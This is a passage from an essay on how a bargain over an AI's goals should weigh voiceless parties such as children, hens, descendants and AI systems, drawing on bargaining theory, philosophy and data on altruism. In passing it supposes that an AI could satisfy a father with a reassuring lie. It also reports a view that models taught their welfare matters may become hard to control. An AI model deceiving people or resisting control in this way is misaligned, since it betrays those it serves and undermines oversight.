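It is not clear that anything has gone wrong, since the child and both parents prefer the purchase to doing nothing. But Bergstrom's analysis suggests that the purchase is a wasteful way to make a joint gift. If the parents could give the child the 12 they would have spent, the child would gain 12 instead of 10, and each parent would be 2.4 ahead instead of 1. The parents want to give jointly, like people who would vote for a levy but not give alone. Bergstrom points out that when altruistic people have not yet made the transfers they would all welcome, even a completely wasteful project can look like an improvement for everyone.

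Some economists count children twice on purpose. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning gave future generations weight for their own sake as well as through their parents. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, sets out a simple version with one generation of parents and one of children. The parents' utility is $u(c_0)+\beta u(c_1)$, where $c_0$ is their own consumption, $c_1$ is their children's, and $\beta$ is how much they care about the children. Society adds the children's own utility, discounted at a rate $\rho$:

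$$W=u(c_0)+\left(\beta+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)u(c_1).$$

$\beta$ is the indirect weight the children get from their parents' care, and the fraction is their direct weight. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and society doesn't discount the future, the children have a total weight of 1.5 and their parents have a weight of 1. Protecting the young seems a good reason to give them direct weight, but it is less clear why they should count for more than their parents.

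Eden answers that the parents were once children too. If their own parents loved them just as much, and we also count that love, they have a weight of 1.5 as well, and the two generations are equal again. Eden proves that parental love cancels out in this way when the population grows at a constant rate and society doesn't discount later generations too steeply. Real population growth has varied, but she estimates that if society gives all generations equal weight, ignoring parental love changes the rate at which it should discount the future by at most 0.01 percentage points a year.

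This only works if we count the wishes of the dead. When Eden leaves them out, the error over the next 25 years rises to about 0.25 percentage points a year. A bargain over an AI would presumably take place among the living, so the extra weight would go to the bargainers' children and mostly not to the bargainers.

It also works only because nearly everyone was somebody's child. People care about some animals more than others. Suppose A and B each care about the dog at 0.2 and not at all about the hen, and both animals have trustees with weights of 1. In the multiplicative model, the dog gets 0.35, the hen 0.25, and A and B 0.2 each. If the formula ignored the care, all four would get 0.25. In this example, the dog's extra share comes entirely from A and B, so the hen loses nothing.

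If we add up utilities, as one version of Treich's formula does, the hen can lose out because the dog counts for 1.4 and the hen for 1. A vet with time to treat only one of them would choose the dog, even if treatment did the hen 30 percent more good. A trustee is supposed to free the hen from depending on who likes her, but double counting brings some of that dependence back.

### Is a carer's preference a copy?

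All of this assumes that A's care for the hen is a second copy of the hen's own interest. Many people would deny this, especially in the case of a parent. If a child dies, the parents' grief is a separate harm to the parents, so counting it doesn't count the harm to the child twice.

Eden attributes a defence of this kind to the economist Debraj Ray. On this view, the pleasure people take in their descendants' happiness and the pain they feel at their misfortunes are no different from any other pleasure or pain. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, review the research on counting animals in policy and find the same disagreement. Opponents of including altruism say that it counts animals' interests twice. Supporters reply that excluding it leaves out an important part of human welfare, and that altruistic satisfaction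 is separate from the animals' own welfare and should be counted alongside it.

The defence is stronger when caring is a feeling than when it is a moral judgement. A might not be especially fond of hens but believe they are entitled to room to move. She isn't asking for anything for herself, so it would be strange to treat the hen's extra space as a benefit to her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin was among those who objected to counting such preferences, and Eden notes that the objection applies particularly to moral concern for others. A belief that the hen is entitled to a certain amount would also resemble the case where A wants C to have at least 0.2, in which the double counting disappears on its own.

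We can't tell from A's choices which kind of care she has. She might give up the same tenth of her computing power out of love or out of duty, and most people who help animals probably act from a mixture of the two. Their care can also be mistaken. Dusel and Wieck distinguish pure altruism, which mirrors the animal's welfare exactly, from impure altruism, which rests on a distorted picture of it. A's wish to picture hens in a pretty meadow is her own and not a copy of theirs, but that makes it a worse guide to what would help them.

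If a carer's preference really is her own claim, she should normally benefit when the formula includes it. When the trustee has weight 1 and A and B each have a care weight of 0.2, both prefer the formula to ignore their care. A more devoted carer does benefit from having her care counted. If A has a care weight of 0.8 and B is selfish, A's utility is 0.387 when the formula counts her care and 0.333 when it doesn't. B gets a third either way. So a devoted parent could reasonably object to a rule that ignored her love for her child, while someone who cares a little about hens would probably welcome the rule once the hens had a trustee.

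### Who would appoint the trustee

Carlier and Treich can assume a planner who acts on behalf of animals, because they ask what a good policy would be. A bargain has no planner. A and B can each refuse a deal, so they can also refuse a trustee.

Two selfish bargainers would refuse a trustee, because each gets half without one and a third with one of weight 1. A and B would refuse even if both had care weights of 0.2, because a trustee would lower each one's utility from 0.348 to 0.298, or to 0.333 if the formula ignores their care. The Nash solution is already efficient for the bargainers, so any trustee who changes the outcome must make at least one of them worse off.

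If A is devoted to the hen, A would want the hen to have a trustee, because B would then have to give up part of his share as well. With a care weight of 0.8 and a selfish B, a trustee raises A's utility from 0.303 to 0.387. But B's share falls from a half to a third, so A would have to give him something in return for agreeing. Whether the hen gets a trustee then depends on A's care and bargaining strength, and the trustee was supposed to end that kind of dependence.

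People outside the bargain might insist on a trustee, and there is some evidence that they would accept the principle behind one. Dusel and Wieck report a survey that asked 1,072 people in Sweden how much animals' suffering should count compared with humans'. About 49 percent said equally and 44 percent said less. Only 3.2 percent said that it should count only because people care about animals. However, respondents did not have to give anything up to answer as they did. As Dusel and Wieck point out, it is also unclear what respondents meant by "less". Some may have thought that animals matter less, and others that they suffer less.

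Whoever appoints a trustee for the hens also needs to choose someone who gains nothing from keeping them and whose job depends on how they are doing. Egg producers would be unsuitable, even though they often say that happy hens are productive hens. Lusk and Norwood show why with an invented barn in which the hens' welfare and the number of eggs each hen lays move almost perfectly together. The hens are happiest when there are 298,000 of them, and each lays the most when there are 333,000. But the farmer earns the most by keeping 1.97 million, because the extra hens more than make up for the eggs each one no longer lays.

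The most promising reason for A and B to appoint a trustee is that they may not trust themselves, or their successors, to go on caring about C. Suppose they agree that C should have 0.2, the share their care now gives her, but fear that whoever renegotiates the deal in thirty years won't care about her. They could take their care out of the formula and give C a trustee with a weight of 0.5 instead. The exponents would then be 1, 1 and 0.5, so A and B would still get 0.4 each and C would still get 0.2. C would keep her share even if their successors stopped caring, as long as those successors couldn't remove the trustee.

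That could suit a parent who worries about dying, or people who wish the person born in 2150 well but can't vouch for anyone alive between now and then. However, the trustee's weight comes from what A and B already want for C, so if they want nothing for her, her trustee gets a weight of zero.

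## The view that care for others should be left out of the bargain

Once the hen has a trustee, including A's care for her counts her interest twice, and the simplest remedy is to ignore that care. The last of the four positions would ignore it even if the hen had no trustee, so that A's factor in the Nash product reflected only how A's own life goes. Some defenders of this view want to stop people from exploiting those who are kind, while others object to someone doing well merely because they are liked. A more limited version excludes only ill will.

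### Bargaining as if nobody cared

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from a bargain between rational people who take no interest in one another's interests. Gauthier knows that real people aren't like this. But, as the political philosopher Margaret Moore explains, self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so it is easy to see why we would follow moral rules that further our interests. Gauthier also wants the rules to bind people who don't care about each other. Hubin's *Non-tuism* (1991) quotes Gauthier's statement that moral constraints "must apply in the absence of other-directed interests".

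Another of Gauthier's reasons is that affection makes people easy to exploit. Someone who loves her family may put up with an arrangement that she would otherwise reject as too burdensome. Gauthier credits feminist thought with making this clear.

In a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan, two boys find a cake. One wants all of it and the other wants to share it equally, so an adult proposes giving the first boy three quarters as a compromise. Hubin turns this into a bargaining problem. The first boy's utility is his share of the cake. The second boy cares about the first, and his utility is the smaller share divided by the larger, which is 1 when they share equally. Both boys get zero without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which matches Gauthier's own when there are two bargainers, then gives the first boy about 62 percent, or two thirds on average if they can draw lots. Two selfish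 boys would get half each. The Nash solution gives half each in both cases, so this kind of exploitation depends on which solution the bargainers use.

The Nash solution doesn't always protect A, though. When only A cares about the hen, the hen's whole share comes out of hers in the multiplicative model, and in the additive model B can take more from her by threatening the hen. If the formula ignored A's care, harm to the hen would no longer lower A's fallback, so B would gain nothing in the bargain by threatening it. But A would still care about the hen, so B could demand a ransom from her share after the deal.

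Gauthier's assumption may not apply to A's care for the hen. He took the word "non-tuism" (from the Latin *tu*, "you") from the economist Philip Wicksteed, who used it for dealings in which neither side considers the other's interests. Wicksteed noted that a trustee can drive a very hard bargain with nothing to gain for himself. Likewise, A could be completely indifferent to B's interests, as Wicksteed's non-tuism requires, and still bargain for the hen.

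To leave the hen out, we would have to assume that people care only about their own consumption or experiences. Hubin finds hints of this assumption in Gauthier's book. In one passage, Gauthier says that someone who took no interest in her fellows would not mind what became of her possessions after her death. Hubin replies that this doesn't follow, because a person can be indifferent to her fellows and still care about something other than herself. He also says Gauthier never defends the stronger assumption.

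Gauthier accepts that the unborn, like animals and people born with severe disabilities, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Cohen's way of including more of them relies on the contractors' care for others, which Gauthier's assumption leaves out of the bargain.

Peter Vallentyne objects that the assumption of mutual unconcern doesn't suit a theory that tries to ground morality in rationality alone. What people would rationally agree to depends on what they want, and most people want some others to do well. Hubin also thinks Gauthier has to drop the assumption, because Gauthier wants to show that real people have reason to keep the agreement. In 1988 Gauthier suggested a smaller role for the assumption, but he called this provisional and hoped a less radical change would be enough.

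This objection also applies to a bargain over an AI. A and B will decide whether to sign based on the desires they actually have, so a formula that leaves out some of those desires does not measure what the deal is worth to them.

### Whether it should matter who is loved

Ronald Dworkin objected to counting care for others because he thought it incompatible with treating people as equals. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) sets out and revises his argument. Dworkin distinguishes a personal preference, which is for your own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from an external preference, which is about what others get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. If officials count external preferences, a person's prospects depend partly on other people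 and "the respect or affection they have for him".

Dworkin thought that kindness could have the same effect. A white man might be pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, and counting his pleasure would still favour white people. Likewise, counting the bargainers' love for the dog gives the dog more than the hen gets, even if the dog needs no more.

Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving external preferences out would undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin has to prove. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary.

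In Dworkin's fuller argument, utilitarianism requires officials to weigh everyone's preferences equally, so they can't also give weight to a Nazi's preference that Jews should get less. Chang points out that this argument doesn't cover ordinary favouritism, because someone who feels more sympathy for people like herself isn't asserting a rival political theory. Chang would still exclude that sympathy, because it is partial and the procedure is supposed to be impartial.

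Dworkin's argument assumes that everyone's personal preferences are already in the sum, so each person still has one equal claim when affection is dropped. But neither the hen nor the dog has a claim of its own in a bargain between A and B, so ignoring affection would make them equal only by leaving both with nothing. Anyone who accepts Dworkin's reasoning should therefore want direct weight for both animals. Bergstrom's theorem about ignoring pure altruism has the same limitation.

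### Removing only ill will

Some preferences seem too perverse to deserve respect. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, notes that if we look only at amounts of utility, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which work as output filters by ruling out certain results whatever people want. Goodin prefers input filters, which keep some preferences out of the calculation. He tries to justify these filters by appealing to people's own preferences. For example, people might agree to a truce in which each stops meddling in the others' lives as long as the others do the same.

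The economist John Harsanyi proposed an input filter for ill will. His version of utilitarianism counts people's preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral obligations rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, he wrote, but "not with his whole personality". Chang adds that giving malicious preferences less weight isn't enough, because a large enough crowd that shared them could still outweigh a single victim.

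Harsanyi at first kept kind preferences, including people's greater concern for their family and friends. By 1988, according to Chang, he had come to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice, except where they affect the welfare of the person who feels them.

A rule that removed malice and kept kindness would leave the hen with whatever A's care could get her, but it would add little, because few people wish hens harm. An egg farmer keeps her in a cage because it makes eggs cheaper, not out of malice. A ban on cages, which is an output filter, would stop him, but Harsanyi's filter would not.

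Somebody also has to decide what counts as ill will. Harsanyi admitted he had no clear test. He cited the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but Nelson gave no formal criterion either. If a bargainer wants a cruel farmer to suffer, she may call this justice while he calls it spite, and the Nash product provides no way to decide between them.

Goodin hopes to avoid an outside standard by finding a reason within the sadist's own preferences. The sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. Goodin infers that the sadist implicitly wants public policy to respect that dignity. Even if this argument protects people, it does not protect the dog.

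### What the voiceless party gets

In the three-party model, a formula that ignores care gives C nothing if she has no trustee and a one-third share if she has a trustee of weight 1. But A and B can give her part of their own shares after the bargain. The table shows how much these gifts change C's share.

| Who cares, and whether C has a trustee | Formula counts care | Formula ignores care | Formula ignores care, after gifts |
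|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0, no trustee | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| A 0.2, B 0.2, no trustee | 0.200 | 0 | 0.111 |
| A 0.8, B 0, trustee | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| A 0.2, B 0.2, trustee | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Without a trustee, C does no better than she would if the formula counted others' care for her, and she does much worse when several people each care a little. Leaving care out therefore protects her only if she also has direct weight.

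In the last row, A and B give C nothing extra because she already has more than they want for her. If A were a devoted parent with a care weight of 0.8, she would give her child, C, another 0.2 and keep 0.133.

A parent this devoted would want the formula to count her love if she couldn't make gifts. If she can make gifts, she is better off when the formula leaves her love out, with a utility of 0.404 instead of 0.387. Counting her love would take more from her for the child than she would have chosen to give.

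Gifts can't replace every kind of protection. Suppose one of ten bargainers wants the ban on cruelty, which would reduce each of the other nine's gains by 1 percent. If the formula leaves out her care for others, the ban increases nobody's measured gain, so it fails however strongly she feels. She could later spend her share on looking after hens, but she would have to pay the other nine not to cage theirs. A trustee for the hen, with weight 1, could win the ban if the ban increased the hen's gain by more than about 9.5 percent.

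### Whether the carers would accept it

Many people want nothing more than for their children to do well, and a formula that ignores this leaves out much of what they would ask of an AI. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, criticises economists for routinely assuming that people's preferences are self-centred, an assumption that welfare economics doesn't require. He would include people's concern for how others fare, their views about which actions are right, and even their preferences about how to combine everyone's preferences. Michael Hanemann, whom Chang quotes, similarly pointed out that no economist ever proposed leaving out Catholics who ate fish out of duty when estimating the demand for fish.

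Defenders of the view can reply that A remains free to spend her own share on whatever she cares about. Dworkin's version puts even this freedom at risk, because he would have ignored an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others could have more. Chang objects that ignoring this wish would give officials a reason to make the ascetic consume more, and would similarly count against environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. Chang would let people follow their moral beliefs in their own lives, and would ignore those beliefs only when they concern how others should live or what they should get.

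A may still refuse the deal if she can't make gifts, because in the multiplicative model a deal that leaves C with nothing is worth no more to her than no deal. Even with gifts, two bargainers with care weights of 0.2 do slightly worse than when the formula counts their care, and C also gets less.

Chang's remedy for such cases is a theory of fairness that gives priority to whatever everyone prefers and applies its other principles only when they protect someone who wants to invoke them. A and B could then set aside the rule against counting care, and C would have no reason to object. But if C has a trustee, A and B are both better off when the formula ignores their care, so both want the rule. Their agreement to keep it is a truce of the kind Goodin describes, which each would accept in her own interest.

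Concern for a child is also hard to separate from a parent's own wellbeing. Ng's rule would count a mother's joy or grief and ignore the rest of what she wants for her child. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, observed that parents who make sacrifices act mainly for their children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. Ng's rule would therefore ignore most of what these parents want.

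The rule also has trouble with what happens after a parent dies. Eden points out that a father may be happy because he believes his children will go on to have good lives, and that his happiness doesn't depend on whether they do. If only his feelings counted, an AI could satisfy him with a reassuring lie. Harsanyi thought people want the real thing, not an illusion of it, even if they could never tell the difference. A trustee would protect the children from being neglected in this way, but their father would still not have got what he wanted.

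### Wanting someone to do well and wanting to control them

Parents often have wishes about what their children will want. Hubin, who credits Peter King with the point, notes that this is different from wanting the children to get what they want. A father might want his descendants to keep his religion whether or not it suits them. It seems more reasonable to ignore this wish than his hope that they will have good lives.

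Chang draws a similar line in discussing pornography. A person's moral objection can count as a reason to restrict public displays if it concerns the experiences she wants for herself, but not if it concerns how others should live. In the same way, A could ask for a place to worship during her own lifetime, but could not have the AI keep people in her religion in 2150.

However, leaving out a bargainer's wish to control someone can also eliminate the gift that depended on it. Suppose that in the additive model B is selfish, and A values a unit for a descendant at 1.5 if she keeps the faith and at nothing if she leaves it. If the deal makes her inheritance conditional on staying, and this is enough to keep her in the faith, she gets 0.5. Without the condition, suppose there is an even chance that she leaves. A unit for her is then worth only 0.75 to A on average, so she gets nothing. With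 a trustee of weight 1 and a formula that ignores A's care, she would get a third with no conditions.

The two kinds of concern can also be hard to tell apart, because a believer usually thinks that faith is good for her descendants. One test is whether she would still want them to keep it if she learned that it made their lives worse. But an AI working out what she would want with full information might first have to decide whether her religion is true. The distinction is also less useful for beings who can't run their own lives. A parent has to control a four-year-old to look after her, and people who help a hen have to make nearly every decision for her.

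Ignoring only the wish to control would leave other problems. A could still ask for her own descendants to have more than B's, which Dworkin would count as an external preference, and B could still threaten the hen to get something from A. If every voiceless party has a trustee, the formula can safely ignore all of the bargainers' care and let them make gifts from their own shares. Without trustees, I would keep the concern for others' welfare, because nothing else in the formula protects the hen. I am less sure whether to ignore even the wish to control, since A's descendant might prefer an inheritance with conditions to none.

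## How far people's care reaches and whether reflection would extend it

Without trustees, the hen's protection depends on how much people care about her, and the care weights used so far are invented. Gifts, purchases and votes give some idea of the real weights. Because they reveal what people want now, they are a fairly direct guide to a deal that A and B might sign next year, but a much weaker guide to CEV, which would extrapolate those wants first.

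### Parents and their children

Most people probably care more about their own children than about anyone else without a seat. Economists have studied what kind of care this is through the money parents give to grown children. Suppose a mother earns $85,000, her son earns $15,000, and her care weight for him is 0.2. In the multiplicative model she wants him to have $20,000, a fifth of their combined income, so she gives him $5,000. If she earns a dollar more and he earns a dollar less, their combined income is the same, so she still wants him to have $20,000 and gives him exactly one more dollar.

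Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, tested this prediction with a long-running American survey that follows parents and their children in separate households. Among parents who were already giving, moving a dollar of income from child to parent raised the gift by less than 13 cents. Parents gave about 5 cents more in response to their own extra dollar and about 8 cents more in response to the child's lost dollar. A care weight of 0.05 would explain the 5 cents, but a parent with that weight should also replace 95 cents of every dollar her child loses.

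The test may be too strict. McGarry, in *Testing Parental Altruism*, shows that the prediction can fail even for altruistic parents if they learn about a child's future needs from the child's current income. A mother whose son has a bad year might conclude that he will need help for decades, and keep some money back for later. But the amounts parents pass on over a lifetime are modest too. Altonji and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimate that parents leave 2 to 3 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources in bequests and give about 2 cents while they are alive. In the multiplicative model, a parent's care weight is the fraction of an extra dollar that she passes on, which would put it at 0.04 or 0.05.

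That is surely too low for the four-year-old, since the estimates concern adults with incomes of their own and leave out the earlier years of food, housing and attention. The estimates still matter for a long-lasting deal, because the child will be an adult for most of the time the AI runs. A parent who bargains hard for a small child may be thinking mainly about childhood.

Parents also differ in how much they care. *Childhood, Well-Being and Fairness* (Leroux, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2026) models parents who divide their money and time between themselves and one child. In the model, children of less altruistic parents get fewer goods and less time than other children with the same needs. This follows from the assumptions rather than from measurement, but a bargain would have the same effect. If A's care weight for her child is 0.3 and B's for his is 0.05, the children get 0.15 and 0.025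 of the unit. Leroux and colleagues think the state should make up for such differences, since no child chooses her parents. They also show that it is hard to say which neglected child is worst off, because some need money more and others need a parent's time more. An AI could presumably supply money much more easily than a parent's time.

### Pets and farm animals

Americans spent $158 billion on pets in 2025 (American Pet Products Association, *U.S. Pet Industry Reaches $158 Billion in 2025*, 2026). Farmed-animal groups have a yearly income of about $120 million, up from about $8 million at the start of the century (WellBeing International, 2026). Pet spending is about 1,300 times that income, but the ratio exaggerates the difference in care because owners spend on pets partly for their own companionship.

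Donations are a fairer comparison, since donors don't get a pet in return. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Donating to a Dog Charity?* estimates that about 95 percent of American donations to animal charities go to organisations for companion animals and 3 percent to those for farmed animals. It describes these figures as only a broad indication, but the ratio is about thirty to one, so the gap would still be large even if the estimates were well off.

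Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* counts $259.6 million a year in spending on farmed-animal advocacy by 211 organisations in 50 countries, about 30 percent more than in 2021. Humans kill some 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on whether people will steer the future well. If advocates spent all their money on chickens, they would have about a third of a cent for each one killed. But they have to divide it among many species, and Farmed Animal Funders found that fish and invertebrates get much less attention than other farmed animals.

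Several findings that Treich collects help explain the pattern. People feel more empathy and compassion for species more closely related to humans. An animal's charisma and visibility have influenced decisions under the US Endangered Species Act more than its value for biodiversity or the cost of saving it. People will also pay more to conserve species they know. They rate farmed animals as less intelligent than pets or wild animals, which is at least partly a factual belief and could be wrong.

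People also pay little attention to numbers, as in the oil-spill study. The multiplicative model ignores numbers too, because a bargainer with a care weight of 0.01 for hens sets aside 1 percent of the unit whether there are a thousand hens or a billion. The formula may therefore describe people's concern quite well, but each hen's portion shrinks as the number of hens grows. In the additive model, by contrast, the case for spending on hens never gets weaker if each extra hen is as easy to help as the last.

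### The goats of the Galápagos

People who care a great deal about animals can still want many of them killed. Project Isabela, for example, culled goats in the Galápagos to make room for giant tortoises. Hunters worked from the air and on the ground, using trained dogs and "Judas goats", which they released to lead them to the remaining herds.

Treich estimates each animal's loss by multiplying the years of life it lost, how good those years would have been, and its species' capacity for welfare relative to a human's. That capacity is estimated from the number of neurons in the forebrain. A goat that lost six good years, with a capacity of 0.02, lost the equivalent of 0.12 healthy human years, which Treich values at €17,520. The comparison between species is very uncertain, but with 140,000 goats, even a capacity a hundred times smaller would give a total loss of more than €24 million.

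The people behind the project cared about the tortoises and about restoring the islands' ecosystems to how they were before people brought goats. If A has a care weight of 0.2 for nature in this sense, she would use her influence to have the goats shot, and the goats would do better if she cared only about herself. Surveys that ask whether people care about "animals" or "nature" don't distinguish this concern for species and ecosystems from concern for individual animals.

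The same problem could arise on a much larger scale with wild animals. Treich gives rough totals of 100 billion wild birds and 200 trillion wild fish, and suggests that people underestimate how much these animals suffer because they romanticize nature as harmonious. A bargainer who wanted the AI to leave a wilderness untouched would be using part of her share to preserve its hunger, parasites and predators. She might be right to, since interventions in nature can easily do more harm than good. But if she still refused when an AI could help the animals safely, her care would be for something other than their welfare.

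### Voting for hens and buying eggs

In 2018 California's voters passed Proposition 12, which allowed the state's shops to sell eggs only from cage-free hens. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, reports that 63 percent voted in favour. Cage-free eggs were already on sale for about a dollar more per dozen, but only 25 percent of consumers bought them. The gap is wider when measured by the number of eggs sold. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched votes with supermarket sales in 18,837 precincts and found that support for the ban was on average 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of eggs.

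People also vote for causes other than animals that they don't pay for. In 1976, 64 percent of Michigan's voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers, when less than 15 percent of the beer containers people bought were returnable. But the Californian case has the best data and is the most relevant to the hen.

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. A consumer feels a loss of $\lambda$ for every dozen caged eggs that anyone buys. Cage-free eggs cost $\Delta$ more per dozen, and $N$ other people buy caged ones. She changes her own purchase only if

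$$\lambda>\Delta,$$

but votes for a ban if

$$\lambda>\frac{\Delta}{1+N},$$

because the ban changes everyone's purchase. The average price difference in their data was $1.37. With a million other buyers, she buys cage-free eggs only if a caged dozen bothers her by more than $1.37, but she votes for the ban if it bothers her by more than about a seven-hundredth of a cent divided by ten. This is the additive model's prediction about levies again, with eggs in place of gifts.

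The precinct data mostly fit the model. The gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost relatively more, and narrower where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the study uses as a sign of how many people don't care about the hens. But Vukina and colleagues acknowledge that a single statewide vote can't test the model's central claim that the gap grows with the number of consumers. Taken literally, the model also implies that almost anyone with any concern for hens would vote yes and that the price of eggs would hardly affect the vote.

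Woolley finds that voters were less likely to support the ban where it would cost them more. Sales data show that the median consumer would pay only 11 cents a dozen extra for cage-free eggs, when the average markup was $1.06. The study estimates the ban's net cost to a typical buyer of caged eggs in each of 19,061 precincts, after subtracting any private benefit she got from the better eggs. A simple comparison shows no link between this cost and the vote, but people who care about hens may be willing to accept higher prices, which would hide the link. Woolley finds the link by using only the price differences that came from supermarket chains' decisions about what to stock.

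The study estimates from this relationship that the median voter would pay about $20 a year for Proposition 12. About $17 of this is for improving hens' lives across the state, and most of the rest is for the eggs themselves. The model predicts that 64 percent of Californians would think the ban worth its cost, very close to the share who voted for it.

The $17 gives a rough idea of a real care weight. Median household income averaged about $81,000 across the precincts, so even a household of four people who would each pay $17 would give up less than 0.1 percent of its income. In the multiplicative model, a care weight that small would leave the hens with less than 0.1 percent of the unit. The true weight could be higher, since Proposition 12 was only one reform and people might pay more for others. But this estimate is far below the 0.2 used in most of the examples, even though nearly two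 thirds of voters supported the measure.

Part of the gap between how people vote and what they buy may come from ignorance about eggs. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019), people chose a real snack and then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with eggs from caged hens. About 80 percent of those who had just chosen such a snack voted to ban it. Variations on the experiment gave some support to the idea that people lacked information when they chose, but little to the idea that they were free-riding or voting to express themselves. Free-riding could still explain a lot of the gap in California. It could hardly have explained much in the laboratory, because a ban on a few snacks does very little for hens.

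### A reform that failed, and what a bargain would do

In September 2022 Swiss voters considered a much broader reform. According to the government's *Factory Farming Initiative* page, it would have written the dignity of farm animals into the constitution and required every farm to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the country's organic label. Imports would have had to comply too. The government objected that this would break trade agreements and raise food prices, and pointed out that Swiss animal-protection law was already among the strictest in the world. JURIST's *Switzerland voters reject proposal to declare factory farming unconstitutional* (2022) reports that 62.86 percent voted no, almost the same share that had voted yes in California.

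Early polls had been about even, according to Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming averting price crisis, flags industry*. According to the campaign's own account, in Peter's post *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*, the debate came to focus on whether existing law was strict enough. The campaigners thought they had asked for too much at once, and their opponents also had far more money. The clearest lesson from the follow-up surveys was that agricultural policy doesn't change without farmers' support.

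A bargain over an AI's aims would be more like these votes than like shopping, because a bargainer can agree to help hens on condition that everyone else does, while a shopper acts alone. The share of Californians who bought cage-free eggs, 25 percent, is therefore a poor guide to what a bargain would give hens.

The 63 percent vote for the ban is not a very good guide to what a bargain would adopt, because the Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's gains and so depends on how much each person gains or loses. If a reform reduced each opponent's gain from the deal by 1 percent, and bargainers were divided as the Californians were, it would raise the product if each supporter's gain rose by more than about 0.6 percent. If they were divided as the Swiss were, each supporter's gain would have to rise by more than about 1.7 percent. A bargain could therefore adopt a reform that most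 people opposed, or reject one that most people mildly favoured.

Farmers would also have a stronger position in a bargain than in a referendum. California's egg producers could not stop Proposition 12 once voters had approved it, but a bargaining group that made its living from eggs could refuse to sign. The most useful evidence for predicting a bargain is therefore an estimate like Woolley's of how much people would pay for a collective change, along with an estimate of how much the change would cost its opponents.

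A protection can last long after people agree to it, but the animals covered by Proposition 12 still needed organised defenders eight years after voters approved it. Millstein (2026), in *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives*, describes how the law survived attacks from Congress, the Trump administration and the pork industry. Later that year, Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* (2026) announced the defeat of the Save Our Bacon Act, a federal bill that would have undermined the law.

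### Descendants

Bequests show some concern for people who will outlive the giver, but mostly for people the giver already knows. A person born in 2150 is four or five generations away, so how much people today care about them depends heavily on how quickly care fades from one generation to the next.

Suppose a bargainer sets aside 0.05 of her resources for her children, roughly what the estimates for adult children imply, and that every couple has two children. Each generation of her descendants is then twice as large as the one before. If her care for each person halves with each generation, every generation gets the same 0.05. If it instead falls to a quarter of its previous level each time, each generation gets half as much as the one before, and the fifth, counting her children as the first, gets about 0.003.

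Halving matches genetic relatedness, since each generation of descendants shares about half as many of her genes as the one before. But her care can't follow this pattern indefinitely. At 0.05 per generation, she would have given away everything she had after twenty generations, so her care must eventually fall faster.

People who leave little to their great-grandchildren may expect their own children to look after those descendants, so small bequests are weak evidence that nobody cares about the distant future. Some groups of players voted to save a shared resource for strangers in the next group, which suggests that people care somewhat. But none of those players had to think about a stranger five groups later.

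### AI systems

People disagree about whether there is anyone to care about in the case of AI systems. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that users must not subject its models to prolonged and pointless cruelty. The rule took effect in November and covers only extreme cases. Anthropic says it is very uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems aren't conscious and can't suffer. He considers it dangerous to protect their welfare, because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters may become very hard to control.

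We can't tell from the ban how much anyone would give up for a model, since very few users want to spend hours tormenting one. Suleyman's objection matters more for a bargain. If he is right, protecting AI systems would put people at risk, and bargainers who cared only a little about the systems would probably refuse to protect them. His disagreement with Anthropic is also at least partly factual, so better information could change people's care for AI systems far more than their care for dogs.

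Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI model can feel. In the additive model, she values a unit for the AI at 0.6 of a unit for herself if it can feel and at nothing if it can't, so her care weight is now 0.06. If she learned the truth, her weight would become either 0.6 or zero. Two bargainers like A would give the AI nothing today, but if they learned that it could feel, their combined weight would be 1.2, which is above the threshold for giving.

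The systems' behaviour might not help settle the question. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and really enjoy their servitude, and that this might still be wrong. A bargainer who waited for such minds to object would not find out if it were.

### Mistakes that knowledge could correct

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to correct people's neglect of animals if the neglect is a mistake. Some of it probably is. Evidence could change the mind of someone who thinks pigs are much less intelligent than dogs. Someone who offers the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 would probably admit that her answers are inconsistent if she saw them together. But she could make them consistent by offering either more for the large group or less for the small one. And a family that loves its own dog more than an unknown hen isn't making a mistake.

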